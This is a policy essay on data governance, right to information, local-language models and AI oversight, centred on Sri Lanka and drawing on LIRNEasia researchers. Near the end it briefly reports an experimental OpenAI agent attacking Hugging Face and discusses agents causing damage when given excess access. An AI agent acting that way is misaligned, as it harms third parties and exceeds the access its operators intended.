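These are expert judgements rather than scores, and accounts of the study differ on some of them. Muhammad Aslam Hayat, who researched Pakistan for the study, used nearly the same slides at a meeting of South Asian telecommunications regulators in Islamabad and called Pakistan a good example of open policymaking (Hayat, 2025). A Manila Times article, reposted by BIIA as *Data governance protects basic rights, enhances transparency, promotes inclusion*, reports that Pakistan does have an open data portal and that the Philippines has no law on keeping data in the country. The table is therefore more useful for finding policies to copy than for ranking countries.

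An independent paper, *Strengthening Open Government Data for Digital Cooperation in ASEAN* (Prilliadi and Mahusin, 2025), also describes open government data in Southeast Asia as fragmented, despite progress in several countries.

In LIRNEasia's *Influencing data governance in South and Southeast Asia* (2024), the slides from a training course, Prakash explains that Indian officials used to have to weigh privacy against the public interest before refusing to release personal information, but the country's 2023 data protection law removes that test and gives personal information blanket protection. Prakash also believes the law effectively prohibits the large-scale text collection that search engines and AI models depend on.

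In Nepal, government departments often don't share data with one another, partly because they are unsure how far the privacy rules apply. Officials in Thailand are confused about what they can disclose now that a privacy law operates alongside older transparency laws, according to LIRNEasia's *D4DAsia Archives*. The Philippine constitution guarantees access to official records, but no comprehensive law implements this guarantee, so much depends on the executive's discretion.

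Galpaya doesn't expect any country to resolve these conflicts perfectly. At a forum in Bangkok in August 2025, she argued that "we are succeeding as long as we continue making incremental changes" towards a better system, as The Nation's *Data governance* (2025) reports. It is harder to ensure that such changes improve the system. India's change to its information law was also incremental, but in Prakash's view it made the balance worse.

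### Sri Lanka's data protection law and the right to information

Sri Lanka's Right to Information Act of 2016 is a strong law, which the Centre for Law and Democracy ranks fourth in the world. Citizens have used it to obtain information that the state once kept secret, but public bodies are much worse at publishing information without a request. Natesan and Rajapakse cite a 2023 study by Verité Research, a Colombo think tank, in which more than 70% of ministries had put online less than 40% of the information the law requires. In a 2024 study, 35% of the bodies covered were rated moderately satisfactory on compliance, up from 6% in 2017.

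The 2023 study also found that nearly half of the information was available in English, but only 37% in Sinhala and 29% in Tamil. This makes it harder for people who don't read English to follow what the government is doing. It also leaves developers with less official text for building AI systems in Sinhala and Tamil, the two languages that most Sri Lankans speak.

Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in March 2022, but only the part that creates a Data Protection Authority came into force in 2023. Most of the rest was due to start in March 2025. The government postponed it and published proposed amendments that month, and Digital Watch records that amendments followed in 2025. In slides she presented at the same event as Prakash in late 2025, Natesan expected the Act to come into operation in 2026.

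The two Acts conflict on several points. The information law lets officials withhold personal information only if it has no connection to public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. The data protection law defines personal data much more widely, as any information that can identify someone directly or indirectly. Officials could use this wider definition to refuse requests. The courts have so far favoured openness under the information law. In a 2024 case involving Litro Gas Lanka, the Court of Appeal upheld the release of officials' salaries.

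The rules on keeping records also differ. Public bodies must keep new records for at least 12 years under the information law, while the data protection law allows them to keep personal data only as long as they need them for a specific purpose. The data protection law also lets people have their data erased if they withdraw the consent on which the processing was based. Natesan and Rajapakse ask whether an official named in an inquiry report could use this right to have details deleted.

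Both Acts say they override other laws, so these clauses don't settle which Act should prevail. The data protection law allows exceptions for the right to information, but Natesan and Rajapakse think this leaves the conflict unresolved. A board member of the new Authority told them that the Authority would consult the Right to Information Commission and appoint advisory committees, but the postponement put those plans on hold.

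AI developers also face uncertainty under the data protection law. It doesn't exempt personal data that are already public, and anyone who collects data indirectly must normally inform the people concerned, which a developer who copies billions of web pages can't do. The Act waives this duty where it would take disproportionate effort, but the waiver refers to archiving and may not cover AI training.

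Sri Lanka's copyright law protects a work for 70 years after its author's death and has no specific exception for training AI. A developer could argue that training on copyrighted text is fair use for research, but the country's courts have not yet considered such a case. A Colombo company that wants to train a model on Sinhala newspapers would have to accept the risk that a court could reject this argument.

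### Simpler rules or stronger enforcement

Prakash warns that European rules are often inappropriate for developing countries, because their governments have less capacity to enforce them and their companies find it harder to comply. The European Union is reconsidering its own approach after the Draghi report on its competitiveness. In the LIRNEasia training slides, Galpaya likewise calls for policies that suit countries with limited resources, possibly weaker institutions and less transparent lawmaking. She suggests these countries study and adapt foreign laws before adopting them.

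There are still good reasons to follow Europe. Sri Lanka modelled its data protection law closely on the EU's, and supporters argued that this would help trade. But some parts of that model require a lot of expert work. The original Act relied on "adequacy decisions", formal judgements that another country protects personal data well enough to receive Sri Lankan data. The 2025 amendment bill proposed dropping that requirement and making the organisations that send data abroad responsible for complying with the Act. This is a sensible simplification for a new regulator with few staff.

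Natesan found that such simplification is unusual in Sri Lanka, where the government mostly tolerates its lack of capacity. Skilled professionals left during the economic crisis, and the Data Protection Authority has no fund of its own because any fines go to the general government account. Different policies also create overlapping jobs. A public body may need a data protection officer under one policy and an information security officer and committee under another.

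Some rules would be hard to enforce even with more staff. Sri Lanka's Central Bank requires banks' contracts with cloud companies to let it inspect how those companies handle customer data. Large foreign providers use standard contracts that Sri Lankan banks generally can't negotiate. Regulators could instead accept independent security certificates held by the providers, which the draft government cloud policy already requires for public bodies.

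Simple rules can fail too if nobody enforces them. Every public authority in Sri Lanka must send an annual report to the Right to Information Commission, but 78% didn't do so in 2021. The Commission can't prosecute them, its budget goes through the Media Ministry, and there is no complete list of the authorities that should report. Many information officers trained in 2017 have since moved to other posts. The reporting duty can hardly be simplified further, so the government needs to strengthen enforcement.

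Simplifying a law also does harm when it removes a protection. India's blanket exemption for personal information is easier to apply than a public interest test, but it gives officials more room to hide misconduct. The best duties to simplify are therefore those that take up experts' time or that companies can't realistically meet. Hayat recommends both simpler frameworks and well-resourced enforcement agencies, a combination that fits the Sri Lankan evidence better than either alone.

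More state capacity isn't always good for citizens. During the 2022 fuel shortage, the Sri Lankan state showed with its National Fuel Pass that it could use data effectively in an emergency. It now plans to collect biometric data on an unprecedented scale, as part of a digitalisation programme worth 30 billion rupees.

Hattotuwa (2026), in *Digitalisation without rights protections*, describes speaking to about 60 local officials, teachers, students and civil society leaders in Moneragala town, none of whom had heard of the programme. One audience is not enough to estimate how many Sri Lankans know about it, but even the local officials there did not. Hattotuwa argues that foreign donors should require legal safeguards and public consultation in all three of Sri Lanka's languages before they release any money. Otherwise the state could become much better at collecting personal data while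 remaining weak at protecting it.

### Sri Lanka's AI strategy and what should come first

Sri Lanka published a draft national AI strategy in July 2024. The draft proposes a single framework for data governance, which Natesan and Rajapakse support. At the end of 2025 the strategy was still not official policy.

Chandana called for faster action in a newspaper interview that December, which LIRNEasia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026) summarises. He considers it wrong to treat the risks as distant, because Sri Lankan organisations already use AI. He wants the government to update the strategy, adopt it formally and decide which institutions are responsible for what, with enforceable oversight.

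Chandana prefers that Sri Lanka start with soft law, such as guidance and voluntary standards, and build on its constitution, consumer law and Personal Data Protection Act. He thinks this approach suits the country's limited regulatory capacity and the speed at which AI is changing, and he doesn't recommend a comprehensive AI law yet.

In a May 2026 article, summarised in LIRNEasia's *Sri Lanka’s AI ambitions need a strong data governance foundation* (2026), Natesan argues that Sri Lanka must decide how to collect, share, structure and protect data before it turns to advanced AI. In her view, the country already has policies but needs to review and strengthen them, because they remain fragmented and only partly implemented.

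Her order makes most sense for AI that depends on Sri Lankan data, such as a Sinhala language model or a system that helps decide who receives welfare payments. Poor records or unclear rules would damage such systems from the start. Her order makes less sense for the foreign tools that banks and hospitals already use, because those organisations won't stop using them while the government improves its data policies.

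Chandana's approach fits these tools better, but it depends on working laws. Voluntary guidance on personal data has little force if the main provisions of the data protection law don't apply. Bringing that law fully into operation would therefore help under either argument, and should probably come before any new AI legislation.

An AI strategy on its own is weak evidence of a government's capacity. India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan all published one between 2018 and 2025, as a draft or as adopted policy, according to *AI Governance In South Asia*, a report from CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The five countries take similar approaches despite large differences in their institutions and technology. India published its strategy in 2018, six years before Sri Lanka's draft, and has since passed its data protection law.

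Indonesia, which published an AI strategy in 2020, is a closer comparison on data protection. Its personal data law became binding in October 2022, seven months after Sri Lanka's Parliament passed its own, and gave organisations two years to comply. When that period ended in October 2024, most of Sri Lanka's Act was not yet in force. But meeting the deadline did not guarantee compliance in Indonesia. Ibrahim Kholilul Rohman, the study's researcher for Indonesia, reviewed the law after two years in a presentation whose title asked whether organisations were "still breaching" it.

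Pakistan has put more emphasis on AI than on rules for data. Its government promoted AI as a source of growth and better public services at Indus AI Week in early 2026, when its data protection law was still a draft bill. Hayat responded by arguing, much like Natesan, that trustworthy AI depends on good data governance as well as algorithms and computing power. The government has since invited bids to build a national open data system, which would give developers more data but wouldn't replace the missing privacy law.

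## What smaller countries should build and how AI should be held to account

Pakistan's planned open data system is close to what Galpaya thinks governments should provide for AI developers. She doubts that most Asian countries can follow India, which is investing in everything from computing power to finished applications. She suggests that they focus on small models and applications, while their governments supply a few resources that anyone can build on. She also wants people to be able to challenge the decisions AI systems make about them.

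### Why India's strategy is hard to copy

People in the industry describe AI production as a stack, with chips and computing power upstream, models in between and applications downstream. *LIRNEasia CEO Helani Galpaya at the Launch* (Sudusinghe, 2026) summarises Galpaya's remarks on this stack in June 2026, when ICRIER released its report on India's digital economy. India is working at both ends of the stack, which may not be realistic for Asian countries with fewer resources. Many of them might benefit most from applications and small models made for specific contexts.

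India's government set up the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about USD 1.2 billion in funding. According to CeRAI, the mission offers start-ups and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models. It also supports several companies developing Indian foundation models, and it has brought thirty applications to the prototype stage.

Sri Lanka's 2024 budget set aside 1.5 billion rupees, about USD 5 million, for its national AI programme. Allowing for India's population, which is about 65 times larger, and its five-year AI budget, the two governments committed roughly similar amounts per person per year. Sri Lanka's difficulty is its size, because a large training run or a chip factory costs about the same for a small country as for a large one.

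Even Singapore, which is much richer, has been selective about what it builds. It launched a S$70 million language model programme in 2023, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* explains that the resulting SEA-LION models add knowledge of Southeast Asia to open-source models from elsewhere. Tan (2025) told developers in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION doesn't compete with the world's leading models.

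Smaller countries can still copy part of India's approach. The Indian government provides GPUs through approved companies instead of buying them all itself, and CeRAI considers this a model that other countries could use. Sri Lanka plans to do something similar on a smaller scale by negotiating bulk credits with international cloud companies. Developers would then get computing power without the country having to make chips or own a large data centre.

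Galpaya's preference for small models is harder to test, and she puts it cautiously. The main advantage of small models is that they are cheap to run. A model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on one good graphics card, so a hospital could run it in its own building. For difficult reasoning or programming, a much larger foreign model will usually be better.

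Her June advice also fits poorly with her January argument that the companies controlling the core technology will probably take most of the profit. A country that builds only applications leaves those companies in control. But if it can't afford to compete with them, useful applications are still worth having, and it could spend the money it saves on schools or data.

### Which of her proposals are public goods

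Galpaya wants governments to supply public goods, meaning goods that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person's use doesn't deplete. Her examples are open language resources, low-cost benchmarking and assurance of models, and a public data repository. In August she said the state's role was to provide the minimum set of these digital goods for companies, civil society and government departments to build on.

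She expects these to lower developers' costs and increase consumers' trust. A start-up that can download a clean collection of Sinhala text doesn't have to spend months making one. A buyer who can see independent test results has a reason to trust a little-known company. The state also has a good economic reason to pay. Wijayasuriya (2026), who advises Sri Lanka's president on the digital economy, points out in *Remarks by Dr Hans Wijayasuriya* that market forces favour the languages of the most profitable markets.

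By the strict definition, only some of her examples are public goods.

| Proposal | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the provider shut people out? |
|---|---|---|
| Open text collection | No | Not once it is freely available |
| Published benchmark | Not directly, but developers can spoil it by training on the questions | Not once it is freely available |
| Assurance by expert staff | Yes, each check takes up their time | Yes |
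| Public data repository | No, apart from the load on its servers | Yes, if users need permission |

Language resources fit best. LIRNEasia has published collections of Sinhala and Bengali text that include colloquial language and local news. Anyone can copy them, and the copies would survive even if LIRNEasia closed.

Benchmarks are more complicated, because a test works best when developers haven't seen the questions, and a government that keeps them secret must restrict access. The region still badly needs benchmarks in its own languages. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water", and an AI system that misses the idiom could miss an emergency, a failure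 that an English benchmark would not reveal.

India's AIKosh data repository holds more than 3,000 datasets, but it falls short of the definition because users need permission and contributors keep control over how others use their data. These restrictions are sensible for health records, since personal data should not be open to everyone, but they needlessly hinder developers who want to use rainfall records or bus timetables.

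A government can have good reasons to fund something that isn't strictly a public good, but the distinction affects the budget. A text collection costs a lot to make but little to share. Assurance needs staff every year and costs more as more developers ask for it. A small country could make its testing software free, subsidise expert checks for small firms and charge banks the full price.

### Models for Sinhala and Tamil

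Sri Lankans have already built language models, mostly by adapting foreign ones. In *SinLlama*, Aravinda, Sirajudeen and colleagues (2025) extended Llama-3-8B to Sinhala. The American company Meta had released Llama-3-8B as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own computers and train it further. The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, describes a team that produced a Sinhala model with just two GPUs.

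Another method is to connect an existing model to local information. The company Chat2Find has spent years collecting material from authoritative Sri Lankan sources to do this, according to Independent.lk's *A Homegrown Intelligence for a Trilingual Nation*. It has since released an open-source model for Sinhala, Tamil and English, which Independent.lk's *Sri Lanka Achieves AI Milestone* calls the country's first publicly available trilingual model. This method is especially useful for facts that change. If the government amends a tax rule, the company can replace a document without retraining the model.

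LIRNEasia held a public discussion of local-language models in Colombo on 3 November 2026. *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation* (Ameresekere, 2026) reports that Romesh Ranawana, who chairs GovTech Sri Lanka's AI advisory committee, reviewed the country's models and datasets and stressed the need for high-quality data. Speakers from Sarvam AI, a private Indian company, and AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, then presented two ways of organising such work.

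Earlier that day, researchers had discussed several uses of AI in the media, including a project in which language models rank each day's news articles by their risk of unethical reporting so that human reviewers know which to read first. This is the kind of downstream application Galpaya recommends, because it solves a local problem without requiring a new foundation model. LIRNEasia also presented a study of how Sri Lankan newspapers covered Cyclone Ditwah in 2025. The study left out the Tamil press, and LIRNEasia's published text collections don't cover Tamil either.

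Regional cooperation could help Tamil more than Sinhala. CeRAI proposes that South Asian countries pool their language data, with common formats and licences. India has tens of millions of Tamil speakers and a public platform, Bhashini, with more than 350 language models. Sinhala has few speakers outside Sri Lanka, so Sri Lankans will have to produce most of the Sinhala data themselves. If public money is limited, Sri Lanka therefore has good reason to spend it on Sinhala text and on Tamil as Sri Lankans speak it.

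### Whether a local model reduces dependence

In August 2026 Galpaya warned that geopolitics could suddenly cut a country off from AI models that its essential services depend on. LIRNEasia reports that she sees local models that can handle local languages and conditions as a possible way to manage this risk. But if these models are built on a foreign model or use foreign chips, the country still partly depends on other countries. The table compares four arrangements a Sri Lankan ministry might use.

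| Arrangement | If the foreign supplier withdraws |
|---|---|
| A foreign company's model, used over the internet | The service stops at once |
| A local model on a foreign company's rented computers | The service stops until the ministry runs its copy elsewhere |
| An adapted foreign open-weight model on computers in Sri Lanka | The service continues, without the original developer's newer models |
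| A model trained from scratch, on computers in Sri Lanka | The service continues, and the ministry can train a replacement if it can still get chips |

Where a model runs therefore matters more in an emergency than where its developers trained it. The Morning's report says a locally hosted Sinhala model would keep working whatever foreign companies decide. That is true of the copy already installed, including one adapted from Llama, but not of future improvements. Every arrangement also eventually needs new chips from abroad.

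Training from scratch gives more control over a model's content and its later versions. Switzerland took this route, according to Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. For a poorer country, the extra independence is probably not worth the cost. The Guardian's *Governments are spending billions on their own ‘sovereign’ AI technologies* (2025) describes how expensive such projects are and how hard it is to compete with large companies. Some governments have chosen smaller, specialised models instead, as Galpaya suggests.

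A local model is useful as a backup only if it can do the same job. A small Sinhala model might take over a ministry's public enquiries, but probably couldn't replace a powerful foreign programming tool. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) describes a reasonable division in which governments use commercial models for routine, non-sensitive work and seek more control over critical services. A ministry could switch to its backup for a day each year to check that it works.

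Countries in the region could also share computing. A CeRAI paper, which Chandana reviewed in draft, recommends GPU clusters that give priority to projects useful to South Asia. Sharing would spread the cost, but one country's use would leave less for the others, so members would have to agree on who gets priority in a crisis. If India hosted most of the machines, Sri Lanka would depend less on American companies and more on India.

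Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* suggests that smaller countries adapt regional open-source models or train models together. A shared model has an advantage over shared machines because each country can keep a copy that its neighbours can't take away. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, US officials promoted a different route, in which partners build "sovereign" AI with American chips, cloud services and models, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). That would give a country better technology but leave it exposed to the risk Galpaya describes.

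An adapted open-weight model running on local computers looks like the best value for Sri Lanka's essential services in Sinhala and Tamil. The country can keep renting stronger foreign models for other work.

### Human review and the rights to protect

Galpaya's main example of bad AI governance is a poor worker who applies for welfare, is told that "the machine" has refused, and cannot ask a person to review the case. For a review to be effective, an official must be able to see why the system refused the application and have the authority to change the result.

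Mohamed Shareef, a former Maldivian minister who took part in the same August discussion as Galpaya, proposes standards for this in *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). He suggests that half of all reviews should finish within 72 hours and that officers should be able to override the system. He also wants tamper-evident records of each decision, which citizens could see within a day, and 30 days' notice before a supplier changes a model.

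Meeting such standards requires staff. If a system refuses 20,000 applications a month and a tenth of the applicants appeal, the ministry has 2,000 appeals to review. An officer who reviews ten a day can handle about 200 a month, so the ministry needs about ten officers. Some people with good cases won't appeal because they can't read the letter or don't expect to win, so officials should also check a random sample of refusals.

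Someone must also pay when a wrong decision causes harm. The ministry, the company that sold the system and the foreign developer of the underlying model could each blame the others. Galpaya says countries are still far from having the governance they need on liability and responsibility. The simplest arrangement for the worker would be to hold the ministry responsible and let it recover the money from its suppliers under their contracts.

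She also finds that guidelines define terms such as "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" in slightly different ways. She suggests asking what they are meant to protect, and starting from the human and socio-economic rights in UN conventions because so many countries have accepted them. Her examples of human rights problems include misuse of personal data and misinformation that damages democracy. For socio-economic rights, a lender might exclude someone because of a social media score, or taxpayers might have to pay for large AI investments and bear the environmental harm.

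These rights can conflict, for example when a government wants to use mobile phone records to find poor families missing from its welfare lists. The UN's covenant on economic and social rights recognises a right to social security, its covenant on civil and political rights prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, and neither covenant automatically takes priority.

The word "arbitrary" is still useful because it raises the question of whether a less intrusive method would work. If monthly electricity bills would find 8,000 of the missing families and phone records 10,000, the conventions would require the government to justify tracking millions of people's calls and movements to reach another 2,000. They don't determine whether reaching those families is worth the intrusion, but they make the disagreement much more specific than a promise of "ethical AI" would.

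Shareef describes a harder choice for a small island state, between a foreign cyclone model that nobody there can inspect and no early warning at all. The state should probably accept the model, because lives depend on the warnings and officials can compare its forecasts with the storms that follow. Inspection and appeal matter more in welfare decisions, because a wrongly refused applicant may disappear from the records.

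### Auditing with AI and auditing AI

Galpaya told the public auditors at the August symposium that audit offices in small island states aren't well placed to audit other departments' AI systems, and that few organisations can do so even in rich countries. She advised the auditors to use AI in their own work first.

Auditors usually check a sample of payments because they don't have time to check them all. AI can check every transaction and flag the unusual ones. It can also summarise tenders and contracts, or examine photographs to see whether a contractor built a road.

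Suppose a ministry makes 50,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. An auditor who checks 500 at random has about an 82% chance of missing all 20. If an AI system instead checks every payment, catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, the auditor has about 518 payments to investigate, of which 18 are fraudulent. The auditor does a similar amount of work and gets a far better result, provided that they treat a flag as a reason to investigate and never as proof.

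Galpaya expects this experience to teach audit offices how to audit AI and what skills that takes. They could then work with AI safety institutes, public or state-backed bodies that test AI systems and develop ways to make them safe. Together they could give developers toolkits for testing their own systems from the design stage onwards. Audit offices would supply the tests for corruption and auditing, and the institutes would supply the tests for responsible AI.

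One objection is that governments won't wait. Sri Lanka already uses AI to screen for tuberculosis, and its government has invited companies to develop a trilingual chatbot for public services. Chandana argues that the risks are also already present. In addition, an auditor who learns to detect fraud with AI won't necessarily learn to check whether a welfare system treats Tamil speakers unfairly.

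Audit offices can do some of this work now with ordinary methods and without access to the model itself. They can ask each ministry which AI systems it uses, what they cost, how often they make mistakes and how many appeals succeed. They can also decide a few hundred refused welfare cases again by hand. Galpaya's order makes sense for technical testing, but audit offices shouldn't apply it to these basic checks.

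Shareef proposes that small states pool their experts for the technical work. Many have only one to five specialists in their data protection or digital regulator, and he doubts that a three-person office could properly audit a working neural network alone. A shared team could test a product once for several governments, although each would still need to check how its own officials use it.

### AI safety institutes and the most capable models

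Galpaya has said little on the public record about AI safety institutes beyond this advice. On 6 November 2025 she joined a panel in New Delhi about putting AI safety into practice, particularly through such institutes, and Chandana spoke at a related roundtable. LIRNEasia (2025) records that they took part but not what they said, and no recording or detailed report of her remarks appears to be public.

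At the event, the organisers released a study comparing existing and planned institutes in ten countries and the EU. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance, summarises it. The study warns that poorer countries may not be able to reproduce these institutes because they have less money and fewer technical resources, and face local problems such as low digital literacy. It recommends that new institutes adapt to these conditions and involve people from outside government.

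Many countries probably won't have their own safety institutes soon, as Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said when she launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026. The network's plans include multilingual benchmarks and guidelines for buying AI. At the launch, Kenya's technology envoy said his country was the only Global South member of the international group of safety institutes. Sri Lanka could contribute Sinhala and Tamil tests to a network like this for much less than a full institute would cost.

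Sri Lanka's Deputy Minister Eranga Weeraratne said in Shanghai in July 2026 that global safety rules would be meaningful only if developing countries received the technical capacity to apply them, according to LIRNEasia's *Sri Lanka at WAIC 2026* (2026).

Galpaya's published remarks this year on the most capable models mainly concern dependence, jobs and who profits. Chandana has discussed the dangers more directly. Ameresekere (2026), in *LIRNEasia Senior Research Manager Merl Chandana at NewsFirst*, summarises Chandana's August television interview about an incident in which an experimental OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent can plan and carry out a series of actions with little human help. Chandana said such systems pose growing cybersecurity threats and are hard to govern.

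As he does for AI in general, he prefers to build on existing law, in this case by amending Sri Lanka's cybersecurity legislation. He also urges people to treat AI as "normal technology", a view he takes from Princeton University researchers. He thinks people who focus on AI as an independent actor may overlook the human decisions behind it.

This is a good argument for holding companies responsible but a less convincing guide to how much danger there is. An agent can cause unintended damage if its developers gave it too much access or misunderstood how it would behave. A cybersecurity law that covers only deliberate attacks could miss this. If Sri Lanka follows Chandana's advice and amends its laws, it should also hold companies responsible for failing to control the agents they run.
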